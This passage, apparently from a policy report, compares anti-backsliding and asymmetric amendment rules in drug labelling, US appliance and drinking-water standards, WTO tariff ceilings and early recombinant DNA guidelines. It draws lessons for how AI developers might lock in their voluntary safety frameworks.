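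Levine sued Wyeth under Vermont law for failing to warn adequately. She presented evidence of at least 20 earlier cases in which an injection of Phenergan had led to gangrene and amputation. The jury awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic. Wyeth argued that it could not have obeyed both Vermont and federal law, since the FDA had approved its label.

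In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, so federal law did not prevent it from doing what Vermont law required. The company would have been excused only if there were "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. The Court also held that a maker is responsible for its label at all times, even after the FDA has approved it.

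Wyeth's duty to warn came from Vermont law, and the freedom to tighten its label removed the company's best defense for failing to warn. An AI developer is already free to strengthen a voluntary framework, so an asymmetric amendment rule would not by itself expose it to this kind of liability. But if a court decided that the developer had a duty to protect people from its models, a clause letting its head of safety add a safeguard overnight would make it harder for the developer to argue that it had no time to act.

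Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the FDA had already considered the risks of IV push and that a jury should not overrule it. The agency weighs a drug's benefits for all patients against its harms, while a jury sees one injured person and not the patients who benefited from the drug.

### The limits in later cases

*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) concerned makers of generic drugs, who are less free to change their labels. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe disorder that causes involuntary movements. They argued that the makers should have given a stronger warning, since some studies had found the disorder in up to 29% of patients who took the drug for that long.

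Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version. The Supreme Court accepted the FDA's view that generic makers could not use the exception to strengthen a warning on their own, although they could ask the agency to help change it. The Court therefore held, by five votes to four, that federal law blocked the patients' lawsuits. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that this made little sense from the patients' point of view, because they could have sued if they had taken the brand-name drug.

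The FDA (2013) proposed giving generic makers the same freedom to strengthen warnings, even if their labels temporarily differed from the brand-name label. It withdrew the proposal in 2018. Under *Levine* and *Mensing*, a company that can strengthen a warning alone may have to pay for failing to do so, while a company that needs someone else's permission has a defense. This gives companies a reason to prefer a rule that requires permission to tighten as well as to loosen.

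*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) concerned what happens when a drug maker asks to add a warning and the FDA refuses. More than 500 people who took Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had suffered unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Merck had applied in 2008 to add a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA allowed it to mention fractures in the list of side effects but rejected the warning, saying that Merck had not justified it. Merck added a warning about the unusual fractures in 2011, after the FDA had reviewed the evidence itself.

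Merck saw the refusal as proof that it could not have warned patients earlier. The patients replied that the FDA had objected only to the wording, because stress fractures are usually minor and theirs were not. The Supreme Court did not settle this dispute, but it said a maker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then said it would not approve the change. A judge, not a jury, decides whether this happened.

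This limit protects a company that tried to tighten and failed, but not one that gave the regulator a weak or incomplete case. A company also cannot rely on a guess that the regulator would have refused.

### When warnings lose their force

Because drug makers are free to add warnings and face the threat of lawsuits, they have a reason to list every conceivable danger. The FDA argued in *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) that more warnings do not necessarily protect patients better. Doctors may avoid a useful drug if its label exaggerates a risk, and they may overlook important risks if the label also lists many poorly supported ones.

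Drug labels have become long. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (2011), Duke, Friedlin and Ryan examined more than 5,600 American labels and found an average of about 70 side effects on each, with 525 on one label. These counts show that warnings accumulate, but they don't establish that the rule for adding warnings is the main cause, since makers also list many side effects reported in their pre-approval trials. The counts also don't measure how often long labels cause doctors to miss a serious warning.

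The FDA has two partial remedies. It requires evidence of a causal link, which keeps out some warnings that would only protect the maker in court. It also controls the short "Highlights" summary that the 2006 rule placed at the top of the label, which is the part a busy doctor is most likely to read. A maker can add a warning to the full label immediately, but it generally needs prior approval to change the summary, even to strengthen it.

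Some AI safeguards have the same problem. Every additional test or report takes staff time away from other work, which Anthropic gave as its reason for testing less often in 2024. Better protection against theft does not make other protections harder to notice, though it may be expensive. The case for requiring evidence in an AI framework is therefore stronger for a new reporting duty than for stronger security.

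### What a voluntary framework lacks

Nuclear operators and drug makers cannot avoid these rules by dropping their safety documents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes the tests in section 50.54 conditions of every reactor's operating license, which a company needs to run the reactor. A drug maker cannot legally sell a new prescription drug without an approved label. An AI developer, by contrast, can abandon a voluntary framework and keep selling its models.

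Both regimes also begin with a text that the regulator has approved. A nuclear plant operator cannot start with a weak emergency plan and take credit for never loosening it, because the plan must first meet the NRC's standards. An AI developer that writes its own framework decides how strict the first version is, and an asymmetric amendment rule would protect that version however little it required.

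The two regimes rely on different people to find mistakes. Nuclear operators must report their changes to the NRC, whose inspectors can examine the plant's records and interview its staff. Drug regulation depends partly on injured patients, who can sue and force a company to hand over internal documents. Lawsuits work best when a particular product has harmed an identifiable person. They would do little about a weakened safeguard that has not yet caused harm, and they would come too late if the first harm were a catastrophe. For the dangers that AI safety frameworks address, the nuclear approach of checking changes before an accident is the better model, but it requires someone outside the company with the authority to see the evidence and reverse the change.

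## Efficiency and drinking-water standards that may not be weakened

Two American laws have what lawyers call "anti-backsliding" provisions, which forbid a regulator to weaken its own standards. The Department of Energy sets efficiency standards for more than 60 kinds of appliances and equipment. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), it may not adopt an amended standard that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient. The EPA limits contaminants in drinking water, and under 42 U.S.C. 300g-1(b)(9) every revision of a limit must maintain or increase protection of people's health.

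Congress can override either provision with an ordinary law. In effect, each agency can tighten a standard alone but needs Congress's consent to loosen it.

### How the two provisions work

The appliance provision followed years of delay. Congress told the department in 1978 to set mandatory standards, but in 1983 the department decided that nine kinds of appliances, including air conditioners, needed none. A court rejected that decision for eight of them. The NRDC, the environmental group that later sued over methyl bromide, then negotiated a compromise with manufacturers, who faced a growing number of differing state standards. In the resulting 1987 law, Congress set the first national standards itself and barred the department from weakening them.

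The department can tighten a standard only if the new one would save a significant amount of energy, be technologically feasible and be economically justified. Since 2007 it has had to review each standard within six years of its last revision and either propose a new one or explain why none is needed. The department says a revision usually takes at least three years.

According to the U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. Chapter 6A*, the EPA once had to tighten its drinking-water limits whenever better technology permitted greater protection. Congress replaced this duty in 1996 with the present ban on reducing protection, and the agency now reviews the limits every six years and revises them "as appropriate."

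The appliance test compares the energy use or efficiency that each standard requires, while the drinking-water test compares the health protection that each limit provides. If new research showed that a chemical was harmless below 20 parts per trillion, the EPA could argue that raising the limit from 10 to 20 would maintain that protection. The appliance test leaves less room for such arguments, but it also blocks a looser standard that everyone agrees is harmless.

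### The air conditioner case

The 1987 law required most central air conditioners to have a seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER), a measure of cooling per unit of electricity, of at least 10. The department had to decide by January 1994 whether to raise this minimum, but missed the deadline by seven years. On January 22, 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, the government published a standard of 13 that the Clinton administration had prepared. A unit rated 13 uses about 23% less electricity than one rated 10 for the same cooling. Manufacturers had five years to comply.

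The new standard was due to enter the federal rulebook on February 21, its formal "effective date". On February 2 the department postponed that date to April 23 without asking for public comment. The Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute, which represented manufacturers, asked for a standard of 12 instead. On April 20 the department suspended the effective date indefinitely, and in May 2002 it withdrew the 13 standard and adopted 12. It also adopted a definition under which the ban on weakening would apply only after a standard's effective date had passed and the department had finished reconsidering the standard.

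The NRDC, consumer groups and ten states challenged the withdrawal. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit held that the ban takes effect when the department publishes a final standard in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress had set the department's deadlines by date of publication, and the law treated publication as the last step in making a standard. If the ban applied only once manufacturers had to comply, the department could withdraw a standard it had published years earlier.

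The court also rejected the department's definition because it put both triggering events under the department's control. The department could have avoided the ban forever by reconsidering every new standard or suspending its effective date. The department would have lost even under its own definition, because the February postponement was invalid and the original effective date had therefore passed. The postponement was invalid because the department had skipped public comment without a good reason. The department had claimed urgency, but the court would not accept "an emergency of DOE's own making".

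The department objected that a company facing too strict a standard could then only go to court. The judges answered that Congress had intended this, since the law gives anyone harmed by a new standard 60 days to challenge it. The manufacturers' institute had already filed a challenge in another appeals court, and the ruling did not decide that case. The 13 SEER standard returned, and *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps* records that all new units had to meet it by January 2006.

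The *Abraham* decision protects a standard during the years between its publication and its first use, when companies have the strongest reason to seek relief. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard after publishing it but before first using it. A similar rule would have protected the published version.

The case also illustrates Rappaport and McGinnis's objection to unequal hurdles, because an outgoing administration prepared a standard that its successor could not undo.

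### A new class of fast dishwashers

Each efficiency standard applies to a class of products, so the department can try to avoid the ban by moving some products into a new class. In 2018 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that efficiency rules had made dishwashers slow and ineffective. A normal cycle took about an hour when the standards began and about two and a half hours by 2020. The institute asked for a separate class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle in under an hour.

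The department created a class for cycles of an hour or less in October 2020. In December it added classes for top-loading washing machines and dryers with normal cycles under 30 minutes, and for front-loading washing machines with cycles under 45 minutes. The existing energy and water limits did not apply to these classes, and the department planned to set new ones later. The limits for ordinary machines stayed the same, but until the new limits were set, a manufacturer could avoid any limit by making its machine fast enough.

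Under President Joe Biden, the department abolished the new classes in January 2022. It argued that they violated the ban on weakening and that the law did not allow a new class without its own standard. Twelve states sued. In *Louisiana v. United States Department of Energy* (2024), Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit wrote that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. He found that the department had not properly answered evidence that people whose machines clean poorly wash dishes by hand or run a load twice, and had not considered any remedy short of abolishing the classes.

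The court sent the matter back to the department without deciding whether the 2020 classes had violated the ban. But Oldham pointed out that the department could have kept the new classes and required fast machines to meet the old limits. Requiring redefined products to keep their old limits until new ones replace them would close much of the loophole. A similar rule could apply when an AI developer redefines a capability threshold.

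### Delay and weak enforcement

The ban does not make the department produce stricter standards on time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) reports that by 2005 the department had missed 25 legal deadlines for issuing standards. In 2021 it was late on 33 revisions, equal to about half of all its standards.

The ban does not protect a finished standard until the department publishes it. In 2016 officials signed four new standards, for portable air conditioners, backup power supplies, air compressors and commercial boilers, but the department did not publish them. California and the NRDC sued, a court ordered publication, and the department published the standards in January 2020. An AI developer could similarly delay publishing a stricter commitment that its board had already approved.

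Neither provision specifies how many products or water systems an agency must inspect, or how severely it must punish violations. If an agency has fewer inspectors, more companies may ignore its standards even though none of the standards has changed. The agency's choice of test also affects how much a standard restricts manufacturers. The department defended the 2022 repeal by saying that manufacturers could offer "quick" or "heavy" cycles that its standards did not regulate. Oldham objected that this amounted to inviting them to evade the standards.

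The appliance law lets outsiders sue over missed deadlines and unlawful amendments. The Natural Resources Defense Council and several states have done so repeatedly. Voluntary AI frameworks usually give nobody a comparable right.

### The appliance rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. They included 24 actions on efficiency standards: 21 proposed rules, two final rules and one request for information. One of the final rules repealed the definition of "showerhead". Definitions can matter as much as limits, since a cap on each showerhead's water use restricts a three-nozzle fixture much less if each nozzle counts as a separate showerhead.

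According to the Congressional Research Service, the department gave several reasons why the proposals would not violate the ban. One was that the ban protects only the standards Congress wrote, so the department may weaken its own later standards as long as it does not go below the original ones. Another was that the ban does not cover products the department had added to the program.

Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) objects that the first argument would let the department return lighting standards to levels set decades ago, before modern lighting existed. The law bars "any amended standard" that allows more energy use, and it does not limit the comparison to the standards Congress wrote. The argument is also hard to reconcile with *Abraham*. The court held that the 2002 standard of 12 violated the ban because the department had already published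 a standard of 13, even though 12 was stricter than the 10 in the 1987 law.

The department has some support in a Senate report on the 1987 law, quoted by the court in *Abraham*, which said that new standards could not be lower than those "established by the legislation". *Abraham* also does not bind appeals courts outside the Second Circuit. But under the department's reading, the ban would protect none of the improvements the department has made since 1987, which would defeat most of the ban's purpose.

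Congress has loosened some standards directly. In 2025 it used the Congressional Review Act to revoke recent revisions to the standards for gas-fired instantaneous water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. The Act lets simple majorities in both houses cancel a recent rule if the president signs the resolution. It also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a later law allows it, so restoring the stricter standards for these products is now harder than removing them was.

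Courts can also undo a standard, because the ban applies only to the department. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a decision upholding standards for furnaces and water heaters. It told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of the Trump administration's intention to revise the standards, according to Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*. In August a court ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 standards for stoves and ovens, as Farah (2026) reported in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*. The judges faulted the department's procedure, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Douses Biden-Era Gas Stove Efficiency Regs*.

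This review protects companies from unlawful standards, but it could also become a way around the ban. A department that no longer wants a standard could defend it weakly and let a court remove it.

The administration has kept adding proposals. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced one in June, aimed at requirements that it believes raise costs and restrict choice. In July the department proposed to revive a policy from Trump's first term, as Tamborrino (2026) described in *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards*. Under this proposal, a new standard would have to cut a product's energy use by 10% or save at least two quads over 30 years. (A quad is roughly 1% of the energy the United States uses in a year.)

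Requiring a minimum energy saving leaves existing standards in place but makes new ones harder to adopt. The Congressional Research Service tested an earlier threshold of 0.3 quads on 26 revisions from 2013 to 2017. The threshold would have blocked 14 of them, but those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy savings. Those savings may still have been worth more than they cost.

### The dispute over PFAS limits

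PFAS are synthetic chemicals that break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals". In April 2024, the EPA set the first national limits on six of them in drinking water. On May 18, 2026, it proposed removing some of these limits and delaying the others, as the table shows. The limit on mixtures covers combinations of PFHxS, PFNA, PFBS and HFPO-DA, which is commonly called GenX.

| Chemicals | 2024 limit | 2026 proposal |
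|---|---|---|
| PFOA and PFOS | 4 parts per trillion each | Same limits, with up to two more years to comply |
| PFHxS, PFNA and GenX | 10 parts per trillion each | No federal limit |
| Certain mixtures | A combined index | No federal limit |

The EPA calls the removal a "rescission" of its decisions to regulate these chemicals, arguing that the previous administration did not follow the steps the law requires before setting a limit. Since the ban requires each "revision" to maintain protection, the agency could argue that the ban does not cover withdrawing a limit that was never lawful. Under that reading, however, the EPA could not raise the GenX limit from 10 to 11 parts per trillion but could abolish it.

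An agency should not have to keep a rule that it had no power to make. But if the agency can decide for itself that an earlier rule was unlawful, it can escape the ban on weakening standards whenever it finds a procedural fault. It would be safer to let a court decide whether the fault is real and serious enough to cancel the rule. The agency could also keep the rule in force while it completes the missing steps.

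The proposed delay would extend the deadline for PFOA and PFOS to 2031, according to the Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. An eligible water supplier with 8 parts per trillion of PFOA could exceed the limit of 4 for two more years. Its customers would have less protection even though the limit would not change, so a direction test that ignores deadlines would miss this loosening.

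Twenty-six Senate Democrats asked the EPA to withdraw its plan to remove limits (Willson, 2026, *Dems ask EPA to reconsider 'forever chemicals' rollback*). Neither proposal was final by November 21 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*), so the 2024 requirements still applied.

### Whether to repeal the appliance ban

The best argument for repeal is that the department can be wrong. It estimates the effects of a standard over 30 years of sales, so it has to predict energy prices and what people will buy. In 2016 it estimated that its strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quads, and five years later it cut the estimate to 0.25. If new evidence showed that a standard cost more than it saved, the department still could not relax it, and the 60-day deadline for a court challenge would have long passed.

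Mistakes of this kind can hurt people with little money. The air conditioner manufacturers argued that in many states the energy savings would not cover the higher price of a unit rated 13 SEER. Supply House Times' *Air conditioner standard set at 13 SEER* reports that they expected some customers to keep old, inefficient units and some poor or elderly people to go without air conditioning.

Critics also blame the standards for worse products. In the dishwasher case, Oldham cited the department's own estimate that washing by hand uses 140% more energy and 350% more water than a machine. A slow dishwasher could therefore plausibly waste energy overall if it led people to wash by hand. But the estimate does not show how many people do this, and the court was judging the department's reasoning, not measuring what households do.

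Defenders of the ban can answer that the law already guards against bad standards. The department must show that a standard is economically justified, and it may not adopt one that is likely to make useful features unavailable. The ban also gives manufacturers stability, since a company that spends heavily on redesigning its products could lose sales to rivals with cheaper, less efficient ones if the department later lowered the standard. And Congress can correct a serious mistake, as its three revocations in 2025 show, though it is unlikely to have time for every outdated standard.

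On February 24, 2026, the House of Representatives passed H.R. 4626, a bill to allow revocation, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would let people petition the department to revoke a standard. The department would also have to review each new standard within two years and revoke it if it proved technologically infeasible or economically unjustified. Because the bill would also end the six-year reviews, it would weaken the pressure to improve standards as well as the protection of existing ones.

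An earlier version of the bill, printed in a U.S. House of Representatives report, treated revoked federal standards as still in effect under the law's limits on state standards. This could have made it hard for states to replace a revoked federal standard with their own. Manufacturers would have kept the protection from varying state rules that they won in the 1987 compromise, while no longer having to meet the federal standards they had accepted in return.

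The Congressional Research Service describes a milder option: keep the six-year reviews but let the department consider revocation at each one. Congress could add a demanding condition, such as real-world data showing that a standard costs more than it saves and an independent check of the analysis. This would replace the outright ban with an asymmetric amendment rule. The department could then lawfully correct a proven mistake, and would have less excuse for loosening standards through definitions and delays.

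## Tariff ceilings: paying to loosen, and promising less at the start

World trade rules let a country loosen a commitment but make it give something up to do so. Under Article II of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), each member has a schedule of the highest tariffs it may charge. Trade lawyers call a tariff with such a ceiling a bound tariff. A country that has bound its tariff on bicycles at 10% can raise or lower it anywhere between zero and 10% without asking anyone. To charge 15%, it has to renegotiate the ceiling.

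When a country has promised to keep a tariff at or below a ceiling, raising the ceiling loosens the commitment. Cutting the tariff itself from 10% to 4% does not tighten the commitment, because the ceiling still lets the country return to 10% at any time.

### How a country raises a ceiling

The WTO's *Article XXVIII* requires a country that wants to raise a tariff ceiling to seek agreement with the member that originally negotiated it and with the main supplier of the product, and to consult other members with a substantial interest. The country usually offers to lower its ceilings on other products, so that its promises as a whole remain about as favorable to trade. If the talks fail, it may raise the ceiling without agreement, but the affected members then have six months to withdraw promises of "substantially equivalent" value, which can reduce the country's exports.

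A country can use this procedure every three years, counting from January 1, 1958, so the next date is January 1, 2027. At other times it needs special permission, unless it has reserved the right to renegotiate during the current period. If it reserves that right, other members may also reopen the promises they made to it.

A country never has to give more compensation than it would owe for withdrawing the promise completely. If it replaces an unlimited promise with a quota, OAS's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* requires compensation for more than the trade it has cut off, because imports would probably have grown. The formula is in LankaLaw's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXVIII* (2024). Suppose imports were 80,000, 100,000 and 120,000 tonnes in the last three years. The three-year average increased by the average annual growth rate is 122,500 tonnes,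 and the latest year plus 10% is 132,000. The formula uses the higher figure, so a country that sets a quota of 100,000 tonnes owes compensation for 32,000, although it has cut current imports by only 20,000.

The European Union first tried to restrict imports of salted chicken without compensating the exporting countries, and used Article XXVIII when that failed. It had promised to charge a tariff of no more than 15.4% on any quantity of salted poultry. Brazil and Thailand sold it large amounts of frozen chicken with a little salt added. In 2002 the EU reclassified this chicken as ordinary frozen meat, which carried a duty of €1,024 a tonne. The two countries challenged the change, and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the 15.4% ceiling still applied.

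In 2007 the EU agreed with Brazil and Thailand to raise the ceiling to €1,300 a tonne but keep the old rate for 264,245 tonnes a year. Brazil received 170,807 tonnes of this quota, Thailand 92,610 and all other countries 828. For chicken worth €2,000 a tonne, the old duty was €308, so the new duty on imports beyond the quota was more than four times as high.

Like the American dishwasher classes, the reclassification was an attempt to loosen a promise without amending it. Because Brazil and Thailand could challenge it before an outside tribunal, the EU had to use the official procedure and give them something in return. Countries without an established trade had less protection. China had sold the EU little poultry in the years that counted, partly because of an EU health ban, and the EU left it out of the negotiations. A WTO panel accepted this exclusion in 2017, although it faulted how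 the EU divided some later quotas.

### The gap between promises and practice

Many countries have promised ceilings far above the tariffs they charge. The table compares average ceilings with the average standard tariffs that countries charged in 2024, using figures from *World Tariff Profiles 2025*, a yearbook by the WTO and two United Nations trade bodies, ITC and UNCTAD. These standard rates leave out special duties on particular countries and the lower rates in free trade agreements.

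| Economy | Average ceiling | Average tariff charged |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Japan | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| European Union | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| China | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Brazil | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Mexico | 36.2% | 7.4% |
| India | 50.8% | 16.2% |

Mexico could raise its average tariff almost fivefold without breaking a promise. India has more freedom than the table suggests, because it has no ceiling on about a quarter of product categories. Nigeria has ceilings on only a fifth of them, and those ceilings average 120.5%, ten times what it charges.

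Beshkar, Bond and Rho (2015), in *Tariff binding and overhang*, explain the gap as a compromise between discipline and flexibility. In their model, a government has two reasons to want a tariff. One is political pressure to protect an industry, θ, which varies over time and which other governments cannot observe. The other is market power, ω. A large importer's tariff pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, so foreigners bear part of the cost. If η measures how costly the tariff is at home, the government's preferred tariff is:

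(ηω + θ) / (η − θ)

The best tariff for both countries together is θ / (η − θ), which allows for political pressure but not for shifting costs abroad. An agreement cannot just require this tariff, because a government could exaggerate the pressure it faces (θ). A ceiling avoids this problem because enforcing it doesn't require knowing θ. The best ceiling leaves some room for real pressure while limiting the harm to foreigners.

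The table applies the model's formulas to a small importer and a large one, assuming η is 2 and political pressure is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4.

| | Small importer (ω = 0.02) | Large importer (ω = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs it would choose if free | 2% to 27.5% | 10% to 37.5% |
| Best ceiling | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| How often its tariff is at the ceiling | 16% of the time | 89% of the time |

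The small importer's tariffs do little harm abroad, so it gets a higher ceiling and usually stays below it. The large importer would like higher tariffs but gets a much lower ceiling.

Beshkar and colleagues tested this on 108 WTO members, using more than 400,000 combinations of country and product. They chose data from 2007 because nearly all the original members had finished phasing in their promises by then and the financial crisis had not yet disrupted trade. Tariffs were below the ceiling in 53% of cases and exactly at it in 15%, but those 15% covered half of all imports by value. Ceilings were lower where a country bought a larger share of the world's imports of a product. Moving from the median share to the 75th percentile lowered the expected ceiling by about 4.4 percentage points. Each extra point on a ten-point index of political instability raised the expected ceiling by about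 the same amount.

The finding on market power held up in most of the checks, but the one on instability is weaker. The index describes a whole country rather than the pressure from each industry, and its effect was not statistically significant among developing countries alone, which have most of the large gaps. The study supports the idea that governments make weaker promises to keep flexibility. But all the countries it compares are subject to Article XXVIII, so it cannot show how much lower their ceilings would be if governments could raise them freely.

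Countries that joined the WTO after its founding accepted lower tariff ceilings than the original members, other things being equal. Beshkar and colleagues suggest that the process of joining may impose stricter terms. If so, parties that need something from the others won't necessarily start with weak promises.

### Insurance or an empty promise

A ceiling well above the current tariff can still be useful. An exporter that builds a factory to supply Mexico knows roughly how high the tariff could rise. Sala, Schröder and Yalcin (2010), cited by Beshkar and colleagues, show that such a ceiling can increase trade by making it less risky to enter a market, even if it never forces a tariff down. A government with room to raise tariffs in a crisis also has less reason to break the agreement or leave it.

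But a ceiling protects exporters only against tariffs above it, and some ceilings are so high that few exporters could sell anything at that rate. India's ceilings on farm products average 113.1%, according to WTO's *India*, while the farm tariffs it actually charged averaged 39.6% in 2022. According to an American trade report covered by the Deccan Chronicle, this gap lets India change its tariffs at any time and creates "tremendous uncertainty" for exporters.

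Governments may also use the room below the ceiling for purposes that have little to do with emergencies. *Domestic political competition and binding overhang in developing countries* (Lake and Linask, 2015) attributes the movement of tariffs below the ceiling to lobbying, with exporters and the industries that compete with imports taking turns to press the government. Developing countries' tariffs tend to rise in good times and fall in bad ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments save the room for hardship.

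Both readings can be right about different countries. A ceiling of 10% over a tariff of 7.5% is reasonable insurance, while a ceiling of 120% over a tariff of 12% rules out almost nothing a government is likely to do. The ceilings have barely moved since 1995 (or since a member joined), even where tariffs have fallen far below them. A country gains little by lowering a ceiling if it would have to compensate other members to raise it again.

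### When a large member stops paying

The United States had almost no room below its ceilings when President Donald Trump began raising tariffs in 2025. On a product with a 3% ceiling, even a 10% surcharge takes the total tariff far above the promised limit. The average US tariff rose from 2.4% in January to 20.1% by August, according to WTO and International Monetary Fund figures in BSS's *Average US tariffs now highest since 1910s* (2025). The duties collected that year were lower, at 7.6% of the value of imported goods, partly because the new tariffs applied for only part of the year. USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate?* puts the 2024 figure at 2.4%.

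The United States did not renegotiate these ceilings under Article XXVIII or offer compensation. Canada, China and Brazil began WTO disputes in 2025, and the United States answered that it was protecting its national security, which it considers beyond the WTO's power to review. WTO panels had rejected that defense of earlier American steel and aluminum tariffs in December 2022. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington had blocked new appointments. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so these rulings did not.

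Other members could still retaliate, but the results depended on their strength. China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125% in April 2025. The EU prepared countermeasures but then accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The United States thus raised its tariffs and received a concession, whereas under Article XXVIII the member that raises its tariffs compensates the others.

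American courts did more to restrain the tariffs than the WTO did, but they were enforcing American law. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the largest group of tariffs by six votes to three (Popli 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). It held that the emergency powers law Trump had used does not authorize tariffs. The refunds go to American importers, not to the foreign exporters who lost sales. Officials have processed millions of refunds, but the government is still contesting an order to repay every importer, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

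Four days after the ruling, Trump imposed a 10% tariff on most of the world under a different law, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. The Court of International Trade ruled against this tariff too, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting it during the appeal (ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026)). Congress was unlikely to extend the tariff before the November elections (Wiseman's *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* (2026)), and it expired on July 24.

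The government then used a third law, citing investigations into forced labor. According to Nukta, imports from Mexico, Canada, India and the United Kingdom face an additional tariff of 10%, and those from China, Vietnam and most other investigated economies face 12.5%. Small businesses have challenged these tariffs too. News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026) reported that the trade court would hear their case on September 30.

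The 150-day limit worked as written, but tariffs did not return to their old level because the president had another power to use. An AI developer's rule on exemptions would have the same weakness if it limited only one kind of exemption. Limiting the total time that a safeguard can be out of force, whatever the reason, would be safer.

### A price for loosening safety commitments

The gap between tariff ceilings and actual tariffs is a reason not to judge a lock only by how well it holds. Suppose that without a lock, a developer would promise safeguards that block 95% of attempts to misuse a model, then weaken them to 70% within a year. If a lock led it to promise 80% and keep that promise, the public would be better off within a year. If it promised only 60% and did no more, the lock would have made things worse.

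An outside party could reduce this danger by helping to set the first promise, as existing WTO members do when a country joins. A large customer, an insurer or a government might be able to insist on one. Developers could also publish their current safeguards next to the locked minimum, so that outsiders can see a widening gap and press for a higher minimum. The model by Beshkar and colleagues suggests that those able to do the most harm to others should have the least room to loosen, which for AI would mean the developers of the most capable models.

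Where loosening a commitment would do limited and reversible harm, amendment rules could require a payment instead of banning the change. For example, a developer that wanted to publish risk reports less often might have to pay for an independent review in the months without a report. The developer could then drop a requirement that had become wasteful, but would be discouraged from doing so just for convenience. Unlike the "money burning" in Ambrus and Egorov's analysis, the payment would buy something useful.

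Compensation suits tariffs better than safeguards, however. Brazil and Thailand knew what they were losing, could negotiate for themselves and could accept a chicken quota in return. A dangerous model puts the general public at risk, and better reporting would not compensate them for weaker protection against theft. A rich company might also treat the payment as an ordinary business expense. Where the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, it is better to make loosening a safeguard depend on outside consent than on payment.

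Someone must also be able to collect any payment for loosening a commitment. A developer could deposit money with an independent trustee in advance, under a contract that releases it if the developer loosens a commitment without following the procedure. This would be harder to evade than a promise to pay later. Developers should not copy the WTO's other penalty, which lets the injured party withdraw an equivalent promise. If one company weakened its safeguards and its competitors responded by weakening theirs, the danger would increase.

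## Two safety regimes that came under pressure to loosen

In 1976 the US government adopted strict laboratory rules for genetic engineering, and by 1982 it had relaxed most of them. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero, and it has never raised them. Each regime used the same formal procedure for tightening as for loosening. The laboratory rules could still be adapted to new evidence, but the whaling limits became so hard to change that some IWC members left.

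### Rules for an unknown danger

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. They often put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in people. Some feared that they might accidentally create a germ that caused an epidemic or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

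About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended precautions based on the estimated risk of each experiment. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the scientists expected these estimates to be intuitive at first and to improve as they learned more.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of containment. The lowest was for organisms that scientists considered harmless, and the highest required airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including any release of recombinant organisms into the environment. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the rules applied only to NIH-funded research, but that other federal agencies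 adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, preferred guidelines to a law partly because he could revise them more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency had a conflict of interest because it would regulate research it also funded.

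### From the first revision to the last

The first revision of the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines took two years. The NIH had promised to revise them often but had not set out a procedure for doing so. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, writes that within six months the guidelines clearly needed changes. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infectious disease, who knew that *E. coli* K-12, a common laboratory strain, was unlikely to become an epidemic germ.

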